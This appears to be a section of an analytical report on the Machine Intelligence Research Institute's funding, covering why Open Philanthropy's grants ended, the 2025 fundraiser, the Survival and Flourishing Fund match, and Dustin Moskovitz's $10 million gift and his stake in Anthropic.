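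A MIRI employee's comment during the 2025 fundraiser may help explain why MIRI would not have asked Open Philanthropy for more money. The employee wrote that MIRI mainly sought donors who would let it try many odd projects, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively or defend it afterwards. Open Philanthropy had only sometimes been that kind of donor. Its 2016 review took up a good deal of senior staff time at MIRI, but its committee later gave MIRI far more money with much less scrutiny. The employee did not mention Open Philanthropy, and was describing MIRI's attitude in 2025, not 2021.

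Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015 and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of his short posts, he complained of growing misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded and why. He wrote in late 2024 that one cannot infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often, he said, Open Philanthropy thought a project was good but considered itself the wrong funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He did not discuss MIRI. His warning is worth taking seriously, though he had an interest in discouraging speculation about his employer.

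### Yudkowsky's recollection

The most direct public evidence about MIRI's prospects of funding from Open Philanthropy comes from Yudkowsky (2025). In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted that December, he asked people who knew the organization to correct his account of its history. He recalled its staff telling him in person that two reports by their colleagues represented its view of AI, and that if MIRI wanted funding, it should expect decisions to rest on roughly those views and address its case to them.

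Ajeya Cotra wrote the first report, in 2020. She used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train "transformative" AI, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. She defined transformative AI as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20 to 30 percent a year.

The second report, by Joe Carlsmith, estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith divided the argument into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 percent. Yudkowsky considers this method a fallacy because a long enough chain of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps that each have a 60 percent chance have a combined probability below 5 percent. If people tend to underestimate the probability of each step, those errors multiply too.

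A funder who accepted both reports would probably have seen MIRI as far too pessimistic. The dates also roughly fit this explanation. Carlsmith's report is from 2021, so if Yudkowsky remembers the conversation correctly, it took place as MIRI's last grant was running out or after the grant had ended.

But this is one person's memory of a private conversation, with no date or names, and he has a stake in the matter. Yudkowsky doesn't say that MIRI applied or that Open Philanthropy turned it down. Telling a grantee which premises to address is more like advice on an application than a refusal. He also wrote that he had not engaged much with what he then considered "a lost cause", which is one of the few public hints that MIRI may never have pressed for a renewal.

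Several people disputed his picture of Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had the impression that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone familiar with its grantmaking wrote that many of its staff had put the risk above 10 percent and expected powerful AI within 30 years. Many also thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came soon and was dangerous, so most of the safety money went to work aimed at those scenarios. The same person was sure that getting more people to take MIRI seriously had never been a core objective.

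Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who advised Open Philanthropy or worked closely with it. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would learn that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that attitude was common, Yudkowsky could have been right about the views Open Philanthropy promoted in public but wrong about the views behind its grants.

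The disagreement also began long before the funding ended. A wide gap in forecasts may have hurt MIRI's chances, but Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million in February 2020 even though its advisers had never shared MIRI's outlook.

### Habryka's claim

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. In 2024 he wrote that "MIRI could not get OP [Open Philanthropy] funding". He listed MIRI among many organizations that he thought Open Philanthropy would no longer support, including Lightcone itself and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that had recently closed.

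Habryka argued more broadly that Open Philanthropy had begun to avoid anyone who might embarrass it or Moskovitz. He thought that it now funded people to work on the long-term future only if they were unlikely to say anything strange or controversial. He also believed that it would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was a major donor to the Democratic Party. He expected that Open Philanthropy would not admit any of this, since doing so would itself be embarrassing, and would instead give grantees less money until they took the hint.

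He labelled the comment as "speculating about adversarial and somewhat deceptive PR optimization". He was confident about the broad trend but thought he was more likely than usual to have made mistakes. He was an interested party, since Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programmes.

His evidence was weaker for MIRI than for some other organizations. When someone asked which groups had lost all their support because part of their work was in an unwelcome area, he named Lightcone, two summer programmes for talented students and several projects in the Czech Republic. He said multiple Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed the policy to him. He did not include MIRI among his examples or describe any application or conversation involving it.

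A reader objected that listing the Future of Humanity Institute was misleading, because Open Philanthropy had awarded it almost £15 million in 2017 and 2018. Habryka answered that he was referring to what Open Philanthropy had since become. Read the same way, his sentence about MIRI is a prediction of what would have happened if MIRI had applied in 2024, and it doesn't explain why the earlier support ended.

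Someone else suggested that Open Philanthropy simply funded few technical safety groups of any kind. Its website listed only two people making technical grants, and the money seemed to go mainly to MATS, the research groups METR, Apollo and FAR AI, and some academics. Habryka agreed that people often overlooked how limited the technical grantmaking was, but said that Open Philanthropy was still by far the biggest funder in the field. He guessed that it spent about $50 million a year on technical work. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 gave the same figure for that year.

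The small number of grantees makes MIRI's absence less surprising. Open Philanthropy probably could have afforded to fund MIRI, since the $50 million total is more than eleven times what it had been giving MIRI each year. But by 2024, MIRI had cut its technical research so much that a technical grantmaker had little left to fund.

A third critic, more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, had seen Open Philanthropy try "to block or restrain" several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. Open Philanthropy would probably have said that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The critic thought it had made this trade-off badly, though it had become less obstructive over time. If the account is accurate, MIRI's communications strategy would have been hard for Open Philanthropy to support in its early years, but MIRI did not adopt that strategy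 until well after the grants had ended.

### The date of the change

Habryka gave the clearest dates in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted. He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

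In an earlier exchange with Muehlhauser, Habryka said that until 2023 staff told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought was much better than average. Good Ventures approved almost everything they recommended. Muehlhauser denied that it had ever been safe to assume such a grant would be approved, since staff often disagreed and did not decide by majority vote.

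If Habryka is right, reputation is a poor explanation for why MIRI's grant was not renewed, because staff who wanted to renew it in early 2022 could probably have got the money from Good Ventures. In that case, either staff did not want to renew it or the question never came up.

One participant in the 2024 discussion suspected that Open Philanthropy had become more cautious because Karnofsky had stepped back from running it. That explanation doesn't fit either, because he was still one of its two chief executives in early 2022.

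### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and that it did not plan to enter new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees and wrote that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk. It also wrote that its staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited attention.

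Neither organization published a full list of the areas. One commenter listed the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, along with "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Habryka's examples suggested that efforts to build the rationality community, a movement with close ties to MIRI, had also lost support. Nobody seems to have named MIRI. The exit could not have ended a current grant to MIRI, because MIRI had not had one for more than two years.

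Moskovitz said in the discussion that every area he funded took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction. For example, his political work made him anxious about retribution, but he accepted this because he believed in the work. Insect welfare needed little money, but it competed with work for chickens, cows and pigs, and after thinking about it for a long time he was still not persuaded. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

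Moskovitz also wanted the field to have more large donors. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had briefly seemed to be one. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Moskovitz became "quite fixated" on the problem again.

He was reluctant to explain particular decisions because he expected people to fight over every detail. A comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quotes his conclusion: "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He is therefore unlikely ever to publish a grant-by-grant account, and theories like Habryka's remain possible.

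People still disagree about how much of that theory Moskovitz accepted. In the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one person pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the story about his reputation an oversimplification, and thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money did and was tired of answering for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to specific misreadings but confirmed the broad outline. Both agreed that reputation played some part.

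Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, more proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it could already direct many such projects to other donors. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million a few months later, but neither he nor MIRI has publicly linked the gift to this change.

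### How far apart were they on a pause?

MIRI did not call for a halt as an organization until after the grants had ended, so disagreement about a halt can't have been the original reason for ending them. It could have made a later grant less likely. The people who led Open Philanthropy's AI work took the danger seriously, but they were less certain than MIRI that it would be fatal, and they preferred to fund other ways of reducing it.

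Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, which he defined as putting the odds below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Yudkowsky is probably the best-known person above 90. In the 2025 discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who is evidently Karnofsky wrote that he would now lower the 90 percent threshold, perhaps to around 50.

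Karnofsky's view of a pause itself was closer to MIRI's. In October 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but that he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He supported responsible scaling policies, under which companies commit in advance to stop if their models become dangerous before they have adequate safeguards. He was giving his own opinion. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had adopted such a policy.

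Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's message, speaking for himself. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He became more agnostic when he also took account of what other thoughtful people believed. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about a technology that nobody yet understands.

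He also encouraged people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to action. But he considered public argument only a small part of the work. Most of the progress he cited, such as export controls on chips and the European Union's draft code of practice, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. This is a disagreement about priorities, and it leaves room for some of MIRI's work.

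Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, sounded further from MIRI in the review of 2024, though he didn't mention MIRI or a pause. He expected the most likely results of AI progress to be "profoundly positive", but thought the catastrophic risks were worth spending money to prevent. He was disappointed that governments had become less interested in safety that year, and wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to the backlash through "avoidable oversteps". The original version of a California safety bill seemed to him to have mobilized some influential opponents. He also thought that advocates of open-source AI had done serious damage by opposing safety efforts, and that safety advocates could perhaps have avoided this with a different approach.

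Open Philanthropy's policy grants followed the same cautious approach. According to Muehlhauser, its AI staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies. Instead, they funded many people, some with opposing aims, to develop, debate and promote ideas. Because Open Philanthropy was very unsure which risks mattered most, it had put most of its money into training people and basic research, including forecasts by the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 it opened its first general call for governance proposals, covering six subjects. Its wider policy portfolio included national policy, self-governance by companies and international coordination. It also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in both Republican and Democratic congressional offices.

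Muehlhauser thought frontier AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and needed substantial regulation. He said Open Philanthropy's grantees often proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. MIRI could have fitted into this varied group, though its research on verifying international agreements would have fitted more easily than a public campaign to shut down frontier AI.

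He also acknowledged that some organizations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. Those connections included Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Accepting the money could have made it harder for MIRI to convince people that it was independent of the companies it wanted to stop.

### Which explanations fit early 2022?

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future. It had lifted the pause by early 2023. The pause could be relevant, although nobody involved has publicly connected it to MIRI. It began nine months after the obvious date for renewing MIRI's grant, so it could at most have delayed a late application.

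Berger's review contains a more promising clue. He thought Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical safety grants sooner, and he gave "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending" as one reason it had not. He plausibly had MIRI in mind, since it had received a good deal of that spending and had declared its largest project a failure in December 2020. But he did not name any grantees or say when the disappointment set in. He came to regret the caution because newer models had made experiments more useful, a reason that applies less to the mathematical research MIRI was known for.

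In the table, "documented" means that the organization concerned stated the fact itself. The link to MIRI's grant is a separate matter.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for the fact | Link to MIRI's grant | When it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about MIRI's research | Documented by Open Philanthropy | Inferred | From 2016 |
| Failure of MIRI's largest project | Documented by MIRI | Inferred | From December 2020 |
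| MIRI did not need more money | Documented by MIRI | Inferred | From 2021 |
| Disappointing returns from technical grants | Documented by Open Philanthropy | Inferred | Some time before 2025 |
| Different forecasts about AI | Reported by Yudkowsky, disputed by others | Reported by Yudkowsky | Probably 2021 or later |
| Pause after the FTX collapse | Documented by Open Philanthropy | Inferred | Late 2022 |
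| Concern about reputation | Reported by Habryka, partly accepted by Moskovitz | Asserted by Habryka | From 2023 or 2024 |
| Disagreement over a halt | Documented in part by individual staff | Inferred | From 2023 |
| Good Ventures' exit from some areas | Documented by Good Ventures | Inferred | From June 2024 |

The first three explanations certainly applied in early 2022, and the next two may have. They are compatible with one another. Open Philanthropy may have had little enthusiasm for a renewal when MIRI had little reason to ask for one, in which case there may have been no refusal to explain.

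## Who paid for MIRI's new work in 2025 and 2026?

MIRI paid for most of its work in 2025, including the launch of the book, from its savings and the returns on them. It needed new donors to expand in 2026. Between December 2025 and early 2026 it raised about $16.3 million, more than 60 percent of it from Dustin Moskovitz.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors to the December fundraiser | $1,802,437 | 11% |
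| Match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| **Total** | **$16,302,437** | **100%** |

### The December fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI set out to raise $6 million, the gap between its expected savings and two years of spending. It hoped to get $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a matching grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It also had a stretch target of $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more experiments. In communications, for example, it wanted one person to follow AI news and the public's response, and another to measure which arguments worked.

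The SFF would match donations to MIRI made by 31 December, up to $1.6 million. The offer seems to have been genuine, although sponsors of matching campaigns sometimes mean to pay the full amount whatever happens. When Mueller (2025), in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, asked why the fundraiser was going so slowly, someone who worked part-time for the SFF explained that any unmatched money would go back to Jaan Tallinn. They guessed that MIRI would have received somewhat less, but not a lot less, if it had asked for an ordinary grant. The SFF wanted to reward applicants who sought matches, because it could then rely partly on other donors' judgement. A poor response would probably have made it less keen to fund MIRI again.

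For most of the month, a poor response looked likely. When Mueller wrote, donors had given only about $273,000. One reader projected donations would reach $368,000 by the deadline and called the situation "borderline catastrophic". Another wondered whether MIRI was doing so little promotion because it had a funder in reserve, but admitted this was pure speculation.

Donors then gave 71 percent of the money in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, barely enough to receive the full match. Mailed cheques, employers' contributions and other late payments raised the total to $1,802,437, so about $200,000 of the donations were not matched.

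With the match, MIRI had raised 57 percent of its target. MIRI called this the best fundraising result in its history. It also suggested that low cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced donations, since cryptocurrency investors had given generously during earlier booms.

### Old donors and new ones

MIRI received 62 percent of the donated money from 155 returning donors, who gave an average of about $7,200 each. Another 195 people gave for the first time, averaging about $3,500 each. The actual number of donors is probably a little higher, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person.

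MIRI's most comparable earlier fundraiser, in December 2019, raised $601,120 from at least 259 donors towards a goal of $1 million. Six years later, MIRI raised three times as much, not counting matching funds, from about a third more donors.

This is fairly good evidence that the new strategy can attract support. More than half of the donors had never paid for MIRI's mathematics, and they gave within four months of the book's publication. It is less clear that MIRI could repeat the result every year, because some supporters had probably been waiting for an appeal. In late 2024 a member of the communications team had told a forum user that it was reasonable for donors to hold off until MIRI properly asked for funds.

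Most of MIRI's old supporters did not return either. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors in its history, so only about 3 percent of the earlier ones gave in this fundraiser, though many of the others may have made one small donation long ago.

Small donors also could not have supported an organization of MIRI's size. Their $1.8 million would have lasted less than 12 weeks at MIRI's median forecast of $8 million in spending for 2026. MIRI expected to spend a lot of time that year raising more money.

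### The SFF and MIRI

The SFF's contribution is weaker evidence of new support, because the SFF already knew MIRI well. By April 2026, MIRI credited the SFF with $3,372,000 in total and Tallinn with another $1,631,447 in his own name. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, the SFF made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. The match for MIRI was therefore about four times the average grant.

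MIRI's change of strategy may have helped it with this funder. The bulletin lists speed limits, off-switches and certification of data centres among Tallinn's priorities. MIRI's governance research is much closer to these than its work on logical induction was.

Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also helped to evaluate applications for Tallinn that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists them among the six evaluators for the main track. MIRI's match probably came from this round, the fund's main one of the year. Their role shows how close MIRI and the fund were. It does not mean that they influenced MIRI's grant, since grantmakers normally keep evaluators out of decisions about their own employers.

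### A complaint about outputs and costs

One reader of the fundraiser post asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the last several years. The reader accepted that MIRI might need to keep dangerous research secret, but thought secrecy was a poor way to raise large sums from the public. The reader suggested that even for a secret project, MIRI could disclose the hours worked, the rough type of project and whether it was still running.

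A MIRI employee, not speaking for the organization, replied that secrecy was not the reason. The employee said that MIRI had published some of its outputs and budgets in some years but preferred donors who left it free to experiment, and that anyone who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give it less money.

The reader was not satisfied, and replied that many other charities changed their projects often and still answered such questions. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what those projects showed about the team's ability to do the next ones.

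The employee named the book and the agent foundations team as successes. They said that small, clear projects tended to work more often, that every project needed someone with an ambitious vision for it, and that MIRI's private estimates of its chances had been fairly accurate. But the employee could offer little help in judging future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried before.

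The reader had the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on costs. A donor can learn from MIRI's audited accounts that it spent $3.8 million on outreach in 2025, but not how much of that went to the book or whether another project reached more people for the same money. Outsiders also can't check estimates that MIRI doesn't publish.

MIRI can reasonably ask for freedom to choose its projects, since few people could have proved in advance that a book would sell. But a donor can allow that freedom and still ask afterwards what each project cost.

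### Two large gifts

The employee had also said that MIRI could usually find allies to pay for particular projects when it ran short. In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, which by MIRI's count at the time was just under $2.8 million short of its target. Moskovitz's $10 million followed soon after. MIRI announced both gifts on 8 June 2026.

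In the announcement, MIRI wrote that all this money had "roughly tripled our reserves", which is generous. MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million before any donations from the fundraiser. Adding the $16.3 million gives $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much.

MIRI's audited accounts lead to nearly the same answer. It had net assets of $12.4 million at the end of 2025, including December donations. It recorded only $818,454 in grants that year, so it can't yet have counted the SFF's $1.6 million. With the match and the two large gifts, the total would be $26.9 million. Neither calculation subtracts what MIRI spent in 2026, which at $8 million a year would have been about $3.5 million by the day of the announcement.

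The fundraiser and the anonymous gift had already brought the total to $16.3 million, just over the two years' spending MIRI wanted in reserve. Moskovitz's $10 million gave it enough for more than three years at its planned budget, or let it raise its spending to about $13 million a year and still have two years in reserve. MIRI said it could now hire and carry out ambitious plans with much more confidence. It started its daily news service and its advertising campaign later in 2026.

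The gift was the second largest in MIRI's history, after the $15.6 million from the cryptocurrency investor in 2021. It was larger than any grant from Open Philanthropy, and equal to more than two thirds of the $14.6 million in general support that Open Philanthropy had recommended over four years. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had paid for those grants too, so almost $25 million of their money has now gone to MIRI's own work.

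### Did Coefficient Giving have a part in it?

Dustin Moskovitz's donation probably did not come through Coefficient Giving, although MIRI has not described how the money reached it. MIRI wrote only that the donation was from him. In the same post it thanked "Dustin", the anonymous donor and "the team" at the SFF. If Coefficient Giving's staff had investigated MIRI and recommended the gift, MIRI would probably have thanked them as well.

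Moskovitz could have paid from his own account, or through Good Ventures without a recommendation from Coefficient Giving. Neither Moskovitz nor Good Ventures was on MIRI's list of top contributors at the end of April 2026, but MIRI names only donors who wish to be recognized, so their absence does not rule out a donation from either.

MIRI did not mention any conditions. When it announced the cryptocurrency gift in 2021, MIRI explained the yearly spending limit in some detail, so it would probably have mentioned a similar limit this time. Moskovitz does not appear to have publicly discussed the new gift.

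Moskovitz had reason to keep his own opinions separate from those of Open Philanthropy, which he funds. In EA Forum comments written in 2024 or earlier, he reminded a reader that its staff did not all think alike and that many of them disagreed with him. He was arguing about the rationality community, whose norms he blamed for allowing things he objected to. He wrote that he could not decide the norms of effective altruism, but "I can control whether I fuel it."

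The gift is somewhat surprising given MIRI's ties to that community, but Moskovitz was complaining about the community's norms and may have judged MIRI's work on AI separately.

He also seems to have become more willing to fund projects around that community. In the summer of 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had accused Open Philanthropy of caring too much about its reputation, announced a new fund. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, listed about $5 million from Moskovitz as tentative support for the first round. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it. The post described planned funding rather than payments, but it is another sign that Moskovitz was supporting AI safety through channels other than Coefficient Giving.

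Coefficient Giving could easily have afforded to fund MIRI itself. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants totaled about $400 million in 2025 and expected them to reach $1 billion in 2026. Smith (2026) reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Alexander Berger told Smith that seeming weird was a disadvantage, but that philanthropy had a natural role in supporting causes without majority appeal.

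Perhaps Coefficient Giving's staff were less enthusiastic about MIRI than Moskovitz was. He may also have wanted to act quickly, or to avoid associating Coefficient Giving and its other grantees with a campaign for a halt. No good evidence supports any of these explanations, so the gift indicates only Moskovitz's own opinion of MIRI.

### Moskovitz and the AI race

In November 2026 Moskovitz told *The New York Times* that AI companies should "slow down and stop racing". This brings him closer to MIRI than many large investors in AI, but it falls well short of the worldwide halt MIRI wants, since a company could slow down on its own or by agreement with its rivals. The remark is only weak evidence of what he wanted when he gave MIRI the money, because he made it about ten months later, when warnings from inside the industry had already made such views more common.

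Moskovitz has a large financial interest in the matter. He invested in the AI company Anthropic in its first two funding rounds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. The wiki's rough estimate is that he put in $20 million to $50 million and holds 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the company, a stake that would have been worth $4.8 billion to $14.9 billion at Anthropic's March 2026 valuation.

In November 2025, about two months before the gift to MIRI, Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. They can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the money available for their charitable work may still depend on how well Anthropic does. No public information connects the shares with the $10 million for MIRI.

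Anthropic's value has since risen a great deal. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, but then fell to nearer $1 trillion. If Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the company had stayed within the wiki's range, it would have been worth $8 billion to $25 billion at the lower valuation, including whatever they had moved to the nonprofit.

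A halt would probably destroy much of that value, so it is hard to argue that Moskovitz funded MIRI to help his investments. A milder slowdown might suit an Anthropic investor if it kept new competitors out, but MIRI wants to stop Anthropic as well.

The more serious concern is that his money could make MIRI less critical of Anthropic, which would be awkward while other safety advocates were turning against the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

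MIRI has not become noticeably more cautious since the gift. It has kept calling for a worldwide halt, with no exception for Anthropic, and has taken that message to a wider public. Moskovitz also has less leverage than a funder who pays every year, because MIRI already has the $10 million and could operate for about two years without it.
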